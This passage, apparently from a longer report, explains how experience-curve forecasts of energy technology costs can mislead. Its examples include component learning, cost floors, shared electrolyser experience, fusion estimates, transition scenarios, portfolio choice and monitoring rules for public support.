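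An even split between experience and outside progress is therefore a reasonable middle case for solar, but it is not based on solar data. The effect of experience in wartime production varied widely between products, and most of the factories made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas solar manufacturers have replaced their designs many times.

### Parts that learn at different rates

A single experience curve also hides differences within the product. Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, consider a product with one part that gets cheaper as production grows and another whose cost stays the same. If α is the first part's share of the starting cost C0, the total cost is

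C(x) = C0 [α (x/x0)^(−b) + (1 − α)]

In their example, the improving part has a learning rate of 19% and makes up 60% of the starting cost. The whole product's learning rate at any moment is 19% times that part's current share of the cost, so the overall rate falls as the part gets cheaper and its share shrinks.

| Cumulative production, as a multiple of the starting level | Total cost | Improving part's share of cost | Fall in total cost over the next doubling |
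|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 43% | 8% |
| 100 | 55% | 27% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 16% | 3% |

The overall learning rate has dropped from 11% to 3%, although nothing about the improving part has changed. An analyst could easily miss this drop because an ordinary experience curve still fits the data well. Ferioli and colleagues fitted one to the whole thousandfold range and got a learning rate of 7% with an R² of 0.95, a better fit than many published curves.

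The fitted curve fails when the analyst extends it. If production grows another thousandfold, the cost halves again at the fitted 7% learning rate, but the true cost falls by only 14%. The fitted curve reaches a target of 40% of the starting cost at a few thousand times the starting production. The true cost never reaches that target, because the part that doesn't improve already costs that much.

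Gas turbines, whose learning rate seemed to halve in the early 1960s, may be a real example. Ferioli and colleagues fitted a set of turbine prices in three ways. A single line gave a learning rate of 13%, with an R² of 0.95. A bent line gave 19% before the bend and 10% after it. The third fit split the starting cost into 80% that fell at a constant learning rate of 24% and 20% that stayed fixed, with an R² of 0.97.

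The two-part curve's slightly better fit isn't strong evidence for it, because it has an extra number to adjust. The 80% figure was also chosen to give the best fit, not taken from turbine makers' accounts. But the choice of curve matters for forecasts, because after another thousandfold increase in production, the single line would put the price at less than a third of the two-part estimate.

The declining rate also appears in models with many parts, each with its own learning rate. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study by Böhm and others of electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In one type of cell, metal plates with a learning rate of 18% made up 51% of the initial cost. After a thousandfold increase in production, they would make up only 24%, because the plates would be 86% cheaper and the rest of the cell only about 54% cheaper.

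Fuel and electricity costs can hide learning altogether. Ouassou and colleagues report learning rates of about 11% for the cost of building plants that make hydrogen from natural gas, and 18% for electrolysis plants. Yet *Component-learning for energy technologies* (2009) found that this learning had no visible effect on the total cost of producing hydrogen, most of which is energy. A forecast that applied the plant's learning rate to the price of hydrogen would be badly wrong, even if the rate were exact.

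However, adding up the costs of separate parts doesn't always work, because it leaves out the extra electricity from a better but more expensive blade. In the wind studies that Ferioli and colleagues examined, the average learning rate was about 7% for making turbines, 9% for turbines including installation, and 13% for the electricity they produce.

### Cost floors and profit margins

The fixed part of the cost is a floor. Newbery (2018), in *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*, adds a minimum cost to the experience curve because he considers it implausible that learning could continue until costs are almost zero. A low floor has little effect on the early years of a price record, so past data can't show where it is, but it can greatly delay reaching a distant cost target.

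Suppose cost has to fall by 75%, and the next doubling of cumulative production will cut it by 20%. On an ordinary experience curve, cumulative production has to reach 74 times today's total. If cost instead has a floor at 20% of today's level, and the part above the floor falls by 25% per doubling, the next doubling still cuts total cost by 20%, but cumulative production has to reach about 800 times today's total. With growth of 25% a year, reaching the target takes 30 years instead of 19.

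Adding a floor to a forecast isn't necessarily safe, because real solar prices have repeatedly fallen below the floors that energy modellers assumed. A material that looks like a fixed cost may stop being one if manufacturers use less of it or replace it. Ferioli and colleagues suggest that competition encourages this, because companies look for savings where costs are highest. A floor based on today's design may therefore not apply to later ones.

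Costs can also rise as a technology spreads. Wind developers tend to use the best sites first, so later turbines may have to go in less windy places or out at sea. Changes in the product can hide progress too. *Technology Learning Curves for Energy Policy Support* (Wiesenthal, Dowling and colleagues, 2012) notes that coal plants were getting more expensive to build partly because designers were making them quicker to start up and adjust. Buyers were paying more for a more useful plant, but a curve of cost per kilowatt would show this as poor learning.

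Changing profit margins have a similar effect on curves fitted to prices. Suppose production costs fall by 20% per doubling, and over six doublings competition reduces the profit margin from 40% of cost to 10%. The price then falls by an average of 23% per doubling. The extra three percentage points can't continue, because the margin has little further to fall. Unlike a short price war, a steady fall in margins looks like learning in the price data, so the range for future prices will be centred on too fast a decline.

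### How much experience does a new technology start with?

A forecaster also has to decide whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much this choice matters for electrolysers. Alkaline electrolysers are an old technology used mostly in the chlorine industry, and they contain relatively cheap materials such as nickel. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers are newer and need platinum and iridium. The stack is the core of an electrolyser, where the water splits.

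Atouife and Jenkins calculated what it would take to cut the cost of Western-made PEM stacks from $600 to $100 per kilowatt. They used a 20% learning rate throughout but varied what counted as experience.

| | PEM learns separately | All electrolysers learn together |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | About 1 GW | About 24 GW |
| Capacity needed | 287 GW | 6,180 GW |
| Total spending on stacks | $41 billion | More than $890 billion |
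| Spending above $100 per kilowatt | About $13 billion | About $275 billion |

The cost has to fall by a factor of six, which takes eight doublings whether the starting stock is 1 gigawatt or 24 gigawatts. The final stock is about 260 gigawatts in the first case and over 6,000 in the second, so the two answers differ by almost exactly the same factor as the starting stocks.

The third row, which Atouife and Jenkins call the learning investment, includes the full price of every stack. The last row uses the usual definition, which counts only spending above the target price. That definition reduces both totals by more than two-thirds but barely changes their ratio.

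Sharing experience makes the target harder to reach because the large stock of alkaline electrolysers already accounts for the early doublings. If the industry adds 24 gigawatts of PEM stacks, their cost falls by almost two-thirds with separate learning, but by only 20% with shared learning, because the same capacity is then just one doubling.

The true answer probably lies between these cases, because the two types of stack use different materials and manufacturing processes, but some knowledge may carry over. If a tenth of alkaline experience also counted for PEM, the starting stock would be about 3.3 gigawatts, and reaching the target would take around 860 gigawatts of PEM, about three times as much as with no spillover.

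Uncertainty about whether learning is separate or shared is almost as large as uncertainty about the learning rate. For the same sixfold cost reduction, the required capacity is 28 times as high at a learning rate of 15% as at 25%. The choice between separate and shared learning changes it by a factor of about 21. A simulation that varied only the learning rate would leave out the error from that choice.

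A long price record for PEM would narrow the gap between the two forecasts, because the same past fall in price would give a lower learning rate when plotted against the fast-growing PEM stock than against the slow-growing total. Atouife and Jenkins instead use a rate typical of other mass-produced technologies in both cases, so the rate does not correct for the choice of stock.

The cost forecast for the rest of the plant also depends on whether countries learn from each other's projects. Pumps, other equipment, design and construction make up most of the cost of an electrolysis project, and Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for them. The United States would have to install about 54 gigawatts to bring its costs for these items down to $1,000 per kilowatt if it learned only from its own projects. If all countries learned together, the world would have to install 189 gigawatts,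 but the United States wouldn't have to pay for all of it.

A statistical range also leaves out changes in policy, because past data can't supply their probability. Limits on exports of factory equipment or on foreign investment may keep knowledge from spreading, so a forecast that was reasonable when trade was open may not stay reasonable.

### Fusion power, which has no production record

Fusion power has no past prices, so *Too cheap to meter?* bases its learning rates on cost estimates for a first and a tenth plant in 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. The studies cover magnetic confinement, which holds the hot fuel in a magnetic field; inertial confinement, which compresses small fuel pellets; and magneto-inertial fusion, which combines elements of both.

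The researchers found no estimates of what a first plant would cost for the last two approaches. They added 30% or 50% to the magnetic estimates instead, because these approaches are less mature. A more expensive first plant makes the later cost reduction look larger. The last column below gives the learning rates recalculated without the added percentages, which shows how much of each result comes from this assumption.

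| Approach | Assumed cost of the first plant | Average learning rate | Average without the added percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic confinement | Published estimates | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Inertial confinement | Magnetic estimates plus 30% | 30% | 24% |
| Magneto-inertial fusion | Magnetic estimates plus 50% | 20.7% | 10% |

Half of the learning rate for magneto-inertial fusion therefore comes from the 50% that the researchers added. The estimates for its tenth plant also rest on only two data points. Even for magnetic confinement, the highest first-plant costs are for two research machines, the international experiment ITER and a planned Chinese test reactor. Counting them as first power plants probably makes the learning rate look higher.

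The researchers themselves consider the implied rates too optimistic. They cite a survey in which experts considered rates of 8 to 20% feasible, and historical rates of 2 to 15% for nuclear fission. Some studies found that fission costs rose. The average estimate for a first magnetic plant is about $12,600 per kilowatt. A tenth plant would cost around $6,000 per kilowatt at a learning rate of 20%, $9,500 at 8% and $11,800 at 2%.

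The simulation's 90% range describes published opinions. Nobody has tested how often such opinions are right, so the range doesn't have a 90% chance of containing the true learning rate.

The technology's design offers some guidance. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt say that complexity and the need for customisation are two important influences on how fast costs fall. A large, complicated fusion plant seems more like a fission plant than a solar panel in these respects. This is a good reason to start from fission's learning rates, but that choice is still a judgement.

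### Does averaging over several models help?

Averaging models helps when the forecaster can list the plausible ones and their forecasts overlap. The combined variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central forecasts. A range from a single model leaves out the variance between models.

If production growth slows to 0.15 a year, the experience-only model of solar's price decline gives a median price in ten years of 57% of today's, with a 95% range of 19% to 166%. Under the same assumption, giving all three explanations of the decline equal weight lowers the median to about 41% and gives a range of roughly 12% to 142%. The combined range is only slightly wider in proportional terms because future shocks already account for most of the uncertainty. The main benefit of combining the explanations is that the forecast no longer relies entirely on one of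 them.

For PEM electrolysers, an average would be misleading because the mean of 287 and 6,180 gigawatts is about 3,200, which neither model supports. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several learning models and checking whether a plan still makes sense under each. Reporting the results separately also shows that the disagreement is about how knowledge spreads, a question engineers can investigate.

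Choosing the weights is also difficult. Weighting models by how well they fit past data would barely distinguish them, because the three solar explanations fit equally well and the three gas turbine curves fit almost equally well. Equal weights are simple, but the result then depends on which models the forecaster lists. Adding two more versions of the ordinary experience curve would give that curve more influence without adding any evidence.

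A government also can't learn from averaging what its subsidy will achieve. With equal weights, the average estimate is that an extra doubling of solar production cuts the price by about 12%, but the actual effect could be 23% or nothing. To find out, researchers need periods like the war, when production and time didn't move together.

Averaging forecasts does not correct an error that all the models share. If every model leaves out a cost floor, or relies on prices from a period of shrinking margins, the combined forecast will have the same bias. The 56 fusion studies may give different estimates of a plant's cost that are all too low. Adding another study with the same bias would then make the average look more reliable without making it more accurate.

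## How should a plan use an uncertain cost forecast?

With a single learning rate, a planner can only compare one total cost per plan. A range of possible costs also lets the planner estimate how likely the plan that looks cheaper is to cost more, and whether it is worth paying to learn which is cheaper before committing to one.

### What would it cost to replace fossil fuels?

Most energy models search for the cheapest mix of technologies, so an error in a cost forecast also changes the resulting mix. Their results vary widely. The online magazine Phenomenal World (2023) reports that ExxonMobil expects oil and gas demand to grow by 13% by mid-century, while BloombergNEF expects it to fall by 7%.

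Way and colleagues instead decided in advance how much energy each technology would supply each year, and forecast only the costs. They compared three scenarios from 2021 to 2070. All three provide the same energy services, which grow by 2% a year.

| Scenario | Fossil fuels | Solar, wind and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Transition | Gone by about 2050 | Grow a little more slowly than in the past for about ten years, then level off |
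| Slow Transition | Gone by about 2070 | Growth slows immediately |
| No Transition | Still dominant | Grow very slowly |

For the new technologies they used the accumulating-shock model. For coal, oil and gas, whose inflation-adjusted prices are close to what they were 140 years ago, they used a model that pulls the price back towards its long-run average:

log c_t = log c_(t−1) + β(m − log c_(t−1)) + e_t

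Here m is the average log price, β is the share of the gap that closes each year, and e_t is that year's shock. In the Fast Transition scenario, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. For oil it is $20 to $110 a barrel in every scenario.

Way and colleagues simulated many cost paths, added up the cost of the whole system, and discounted future spending. Leaving out climate damage, they expect the Fast Transition to save about $12 trillion compared with No Transition at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%. The Fast Transition has about an 80% chance of being cheaper, whatever the discount rate. It needs about $140 billion a year more for electricity grids in 2050, but cheaper energy more than makes up for that. The Slow Transition saves less because the world keeps buying fossil fuels for decades.

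The Fast Transition has a wider range of possible costs than No Transition, and about a one in five chance of costing more. A planner who chose only for predictable costs would stay with fossil fuels and probably pay more.

One objection is that cost declines aren't automatic. Before this study came out, the American think tank ITIF (2022) argued that climate advocates misread cost models when they conclude that the main task is to deploy renewables that are already cheap. It wanted governments to fund research as well. Way and colleagues say their model doesn't assume falling costs, since it gives rising costs a probability based on past data. They also say that sustaining the growth in their Fast Transition scenario will probably require new policies. The 80% is therefore the chance that a fast transition saves money if it happens, and doesn't measure how likely the transition is.

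Another objection is that costs may fall for reasons other than production. Way and colleagues repeated the analysis with the exponential time trend and reached similar conclusions, with larger savings from the Fast Transition. This supports the finding that the transition saves money, but it doesn't show that building faster makes solar cheaper. If time alone lowers costs, the case for building faster depends on the savings from buying less fossil fuel.

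Leaving a cost floor out of the forecast is a more serious concern for wind than for solar. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) forecast each part of the two technologies' costs separately and found that solar will probably keep getting cheaper, while wind may soon reach its floor.

*A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns against applying the learning rate of modules to complete solar systems. Way and colleagues avoid this by fitting their curves to the cost of electricity. But that cost includes interest payments, so falling interest rates would look like learning, and there is no reason to expect more production to keep lowering interest rates.

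Finally, the simulation keeps adding the planned technologies even when they stay expensive. Way and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, since real buyers would switch to something cheaper. The simulated bad outcomes are therefore probably worse than the real ones would be.

### Concentrating or spreading investment

An investor who spreads money over several shares reduces risk, and buying more of one share doesn't make the company better. Buying more of a technology can make it cheaper, which is a reason to concentrate. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, combined the two effects by choosing the mix of technologies that minimises

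f = E[V] + λ Var(V)

where V is the total cost of meeting a fixed demand, E[V] is its average, Var(V) is its variance, and λ measures how much the planner dislikes risk. Each technology's cost falls along its experience curve and then receives one random shock, and the planner pays the resulting cost for every unit.

In one of the paper's examples, a mature technology costs 1 per unit, with a learning rate of 10% and cumulative production of 100 units. A new technology costs 2 per unit, with a learning rate of 13% and cumulative production of one unit. Both are subject to independent shocks of about 10%. The table applies the paper's model to a demand of 100 units.

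| Share of the mature technology | Average total cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.6 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 93.1 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 86.3 | 7.0 |
| 0% | 79.9 | 8.0 |

An even split between the new and mature technologies has the smallest risk but the highest average cost, because too little of the new technology is produced for it to get cheap. A planner who doesn't mind risk buys only the new technology, while a more cautious one adds some of the mature technology, up to about 40% in the study's results.

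Demand matters as much as the learning rates. If the planner needs only 20 units, the mature technology costs 19.6 on average and the newcomer 21.9. For a risk-neutral planner, the newcomer becomes the better choice at a demand of about 40 units. A small country planning alone could therefore sensibly reject a technology that a group of countries should buy.

The best mix can also change abruptly with a small change in the exponent. In an example with two nearly identical technologies, *Wright meets Markowitz* finds that an exponent of 0.70 ± 0.02 for one of them is precise enough to recommend a split of roughly 80:20, but not to tell which technology should get the larger share. Both mixes have the same value of f at the point where the best mix switches, so a small error near that point can reverse the split but makes little difference to f.

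The best mix of the two technologies also depends on whether they face the same shocks and on the discount rate. Spreading production across both gives less protection if the same shocks hit both. A high discount rate favours the mature technology, because the newcomer's savings come late. With low risk aversion, raising the rate from 0.1 to 1.0 per period of 30 to 40 years (about 0.3% to 3% a year) moves all production from the newcomer to the mature technology.

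### Buying a little first

The portfolio model treats the learning rates as known. If the newcomer's rate is instead equally likely to be 15.9% or 6.7%, the average is 11.3%. At that rate, buying only the newcomer costs the same as buying only the mature technology, so a planner using just the average would have no cost reason to prefer either. The next table uses both rates and adds a third plan, in which the planner buys ten units of the newcomer and then chooses a technology for the other 90.

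| Plan | Cost if the newcomer learns at 15.9% | Cost if it learns at 6.7% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mature technology | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Only the newcomer | 63 | 127 | 95 |
| Ten units of the newcomer, then choose | 68 | 98 | 83 |

If the planner has to commit now, the mature technology is the better choice. If the planner can revise the plan later, the trial is better than either commitment. The trial costs about 7 if the newcomer's price falls at the slower rate and saves about 23 if it falls at the faster one. After the trial, the newcomer's expected price is 1.57 at the slower rate and 1.10 at the faster one, and a 10% shock would rarely hide that difference. Even at the faster rate, the newcomer still costs more than the mature technology then, so a planner who compared only current prices would drop it.

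Results from larger models also support planning to revise. Santen and Anadon, in *Balancing solar PV deployment and RD&D*, modelled an electricity system roughly the size of America's, with a decision every ten years until 2050. When the planner could learn from results, the best level of spending on solar research was up to 20% lower in the first decade and up to 300% higher later. When the model included uncertainty but no chance to revise, the best plan sometimes included less solar.

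A trial can still mislead. *Wright meets Markowitz* cites Cowan's 1991 finding that when a planner chooses repeatedly between two technologies, even the best possible policy eventually settles on one, and early bad luck can make it the wrong one. The best choice also depends on the discount rate. Baumgärtner applied a similar method to cars and found that investing in combustion cars no longer minimises cost if discount rates are low and switching is inexpensive. At discount rates above 2%, battery cars still need policy support for this to hold.

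Funding research is another way to get information, and it doesn't require a large market. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, reports that government and university programmes produced 10 of 16 breakthroughs in solar cell efficiency. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, only 7 of 18 experts gave solar a better-than-even chance of reaching $0.30 per watt by 2030. The study advised governments to keep funding research but be cautious about large deployment subsidies. That advice was reasonable given the experts' odds, but those odds were too low, as module prices have almost certainly fallen below the target already.

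### When is a price rise more than noise?

Once a programme is running, its funders have to decide how to interpret a disappointing price. In *Interpreting Interim Deviations from Cost Projections for Publicly Supported Energy Technologies*, Nemet (2008) describes how governments faced this problem after solar and wind costs rose. They could keep paying in the hope that the rise was temporary, or stop and avoid spending billions on a dead end.

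A year later, Nemet's *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies* proposed two measures of whether such a departure was significant. On both measures, wind costs were still within the range of earlier forecasts and solar costs were outside it. The solar result was a good reason to investigate, but it would not have justified ending public support, because the silicon shortage ended and by 2013 modules cost about a third less than the experience curve from 2006 had implied.

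The threshold for treating a departure from the expected price as more than noise depends on the error model. The table gives thresholds for solar modules, using the 14.5% yearly shock and 0.19 autocorrelation from the ten-year forecast. The expected price should account for how much the industry has actually produced, so that slow sales aren't mistaken for slow learning.

| Years since the forecast | Fixed line, top of 95% range | Accumulating shocks, top of 80% range | Accumulating shocks, top of 95% range |
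|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% above expected | 25% above | 40% above |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 62% |
| 3 | 22% | 48% | 82% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 120% |

A price 50% above its expected path after three years would be extraordinary if prices only varied around a fixed trend line, but it is well inside the 95% range if shocks accumulate. A funder who wrongly assumes a fixed line will get too many false alarms.

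However, the wider limits take a very long time to detect a technology with a low learning rate. Suppose cumulative production grows by 25% a year and the true learning rate is 10% instead of the expected 20%. If price shocks are as large as solar's, the expected gap between the two price paths would take more than 50 years to reach the threshold for a one-sided 5% test. With independent shocks of only 5% a year, it would take about five years. Price monitoring can therefore work well for a steady technology, but a funder of a volatile one needs some other basis for deciding when to stop funding it.

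The simplest safeguard is a spending limit. In the example of a 75% cost reduction, a technology with a 20% learning rate needs a learning investment of 7.6, measured in today's unit cost times today's cumulative production. If the learning rate were 10% instead, the programme would have spent 7.5 after four doublings of cumulative production, or about 12 years, and the unit cost would still be 66% of its starting level. Reaching the target would require 409, and a funder who stopped when the original budget of 7.6 ran out would avoid nearly all of that spending.

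Stopping support too early can cost more than stopping too late. At a discount rate of 5% a year, supporting the poor learner through four doublings costs about 5. Abandoning the good learner at the start would give up about 11, counting the savings from the first ten years after it reaches the target. On these figures, the programme is worth starting if the chance of a 20% learning rate is above about one in three. This assumes that production wouldn't grow without the programme; if other countries would buy the technology anyway, a funder who stops early loses much less.

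### A complete forecast statement

The example below forecasts when the average inflation-adjusted price of solar modules will fall to half its 2025 level. The production path follows SolarPower Europe's middle scenario to 2030. The starting price of $0.10 per watt is a round number for illustration that affects only the dollar amounts.

| Part of the forecast | Statement | What a reader can check |
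|---|---|---|
| Data and period | World average module prices and cumulative production over 41 years, ending in the mid-2010s, from Lafond and colleagues | Whether newer data or another price series gives a different learning rate |
| Error model | Experience exponent of 0.380, accumulating yearly shocks of 14.5%, autocorrelation of 0.19 | Whether the ranges follow from the model, and whether it has worked in hindcasts |
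| Production path | Total capacity of 2.9 terawatts in 2025 and 6.6 in 2030, with annual installations then rising by 60 gigawatts a year | Whether the date depends on a boom in building |
| Spending above the target price by 2040 | About $210 billion on the median price path, $30 billion on the 10th percentile path and $1.1 trillion on the 90th | Whether the budget could survive a bad outcome |
| Condition for revision | Review the forecast if the price at the end of 2028 is below 56% or above 120% of its 2025 level, or if total capacity is below 4.4 or above 5.4 terawatts | Whether the forecaster changed the rules after seeing the result |

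The statement also needs a probability for each year. A full version would list them all, but a few years are enough to show the pattern.

| Year | Chance that the price is at or below the target |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% |
| 2030 | 16% |
| 2035 | 39% |
| 2040 | 51% |
| 2045 | 58% |
| 2050 | 62% |

A buyer can look up the year that matters to a contract, and anyone can later compare the probabilities with what happened.

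The chance of meeting the cost target by 2035 depends heavily on how fast production grows. It would be about 80% instead of 39% if cumulative production kept growing at its historical rate. The cause of past price declines matters about as much. On the slower production path, the chance is roughly 60% if outside progress caused half of the past decline, and about 80% if it caused all of it. A careful forecaster would publish these figures next to the main one, because the 39% is based on the assumption that experience caused the whole decline.

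Each spending figure assumes that prices follow a single percentile of the price range until 2040. Real prices move between percentiles, so a full simulation would give a somewhat narrower range of spending. On the 90th percentile path, modules haven't reached the target by 2040, so the $1.1 trillion leaves out the spending needed after that. Average spending is also well above the median.

The price limits for 2028 are the ends of an 80% range, so the price has a one in five chance of crossing one of them even if the model is right. That chance is too high for a rule that cancels a programme, but reasonable for one that only calls for a new estimate. The capacity limits are 10% above and below the assumed path. If installations cross either limit while the price stays within its own, the forecaster can keep the learning rate and recalculate the dates with the new production figures.
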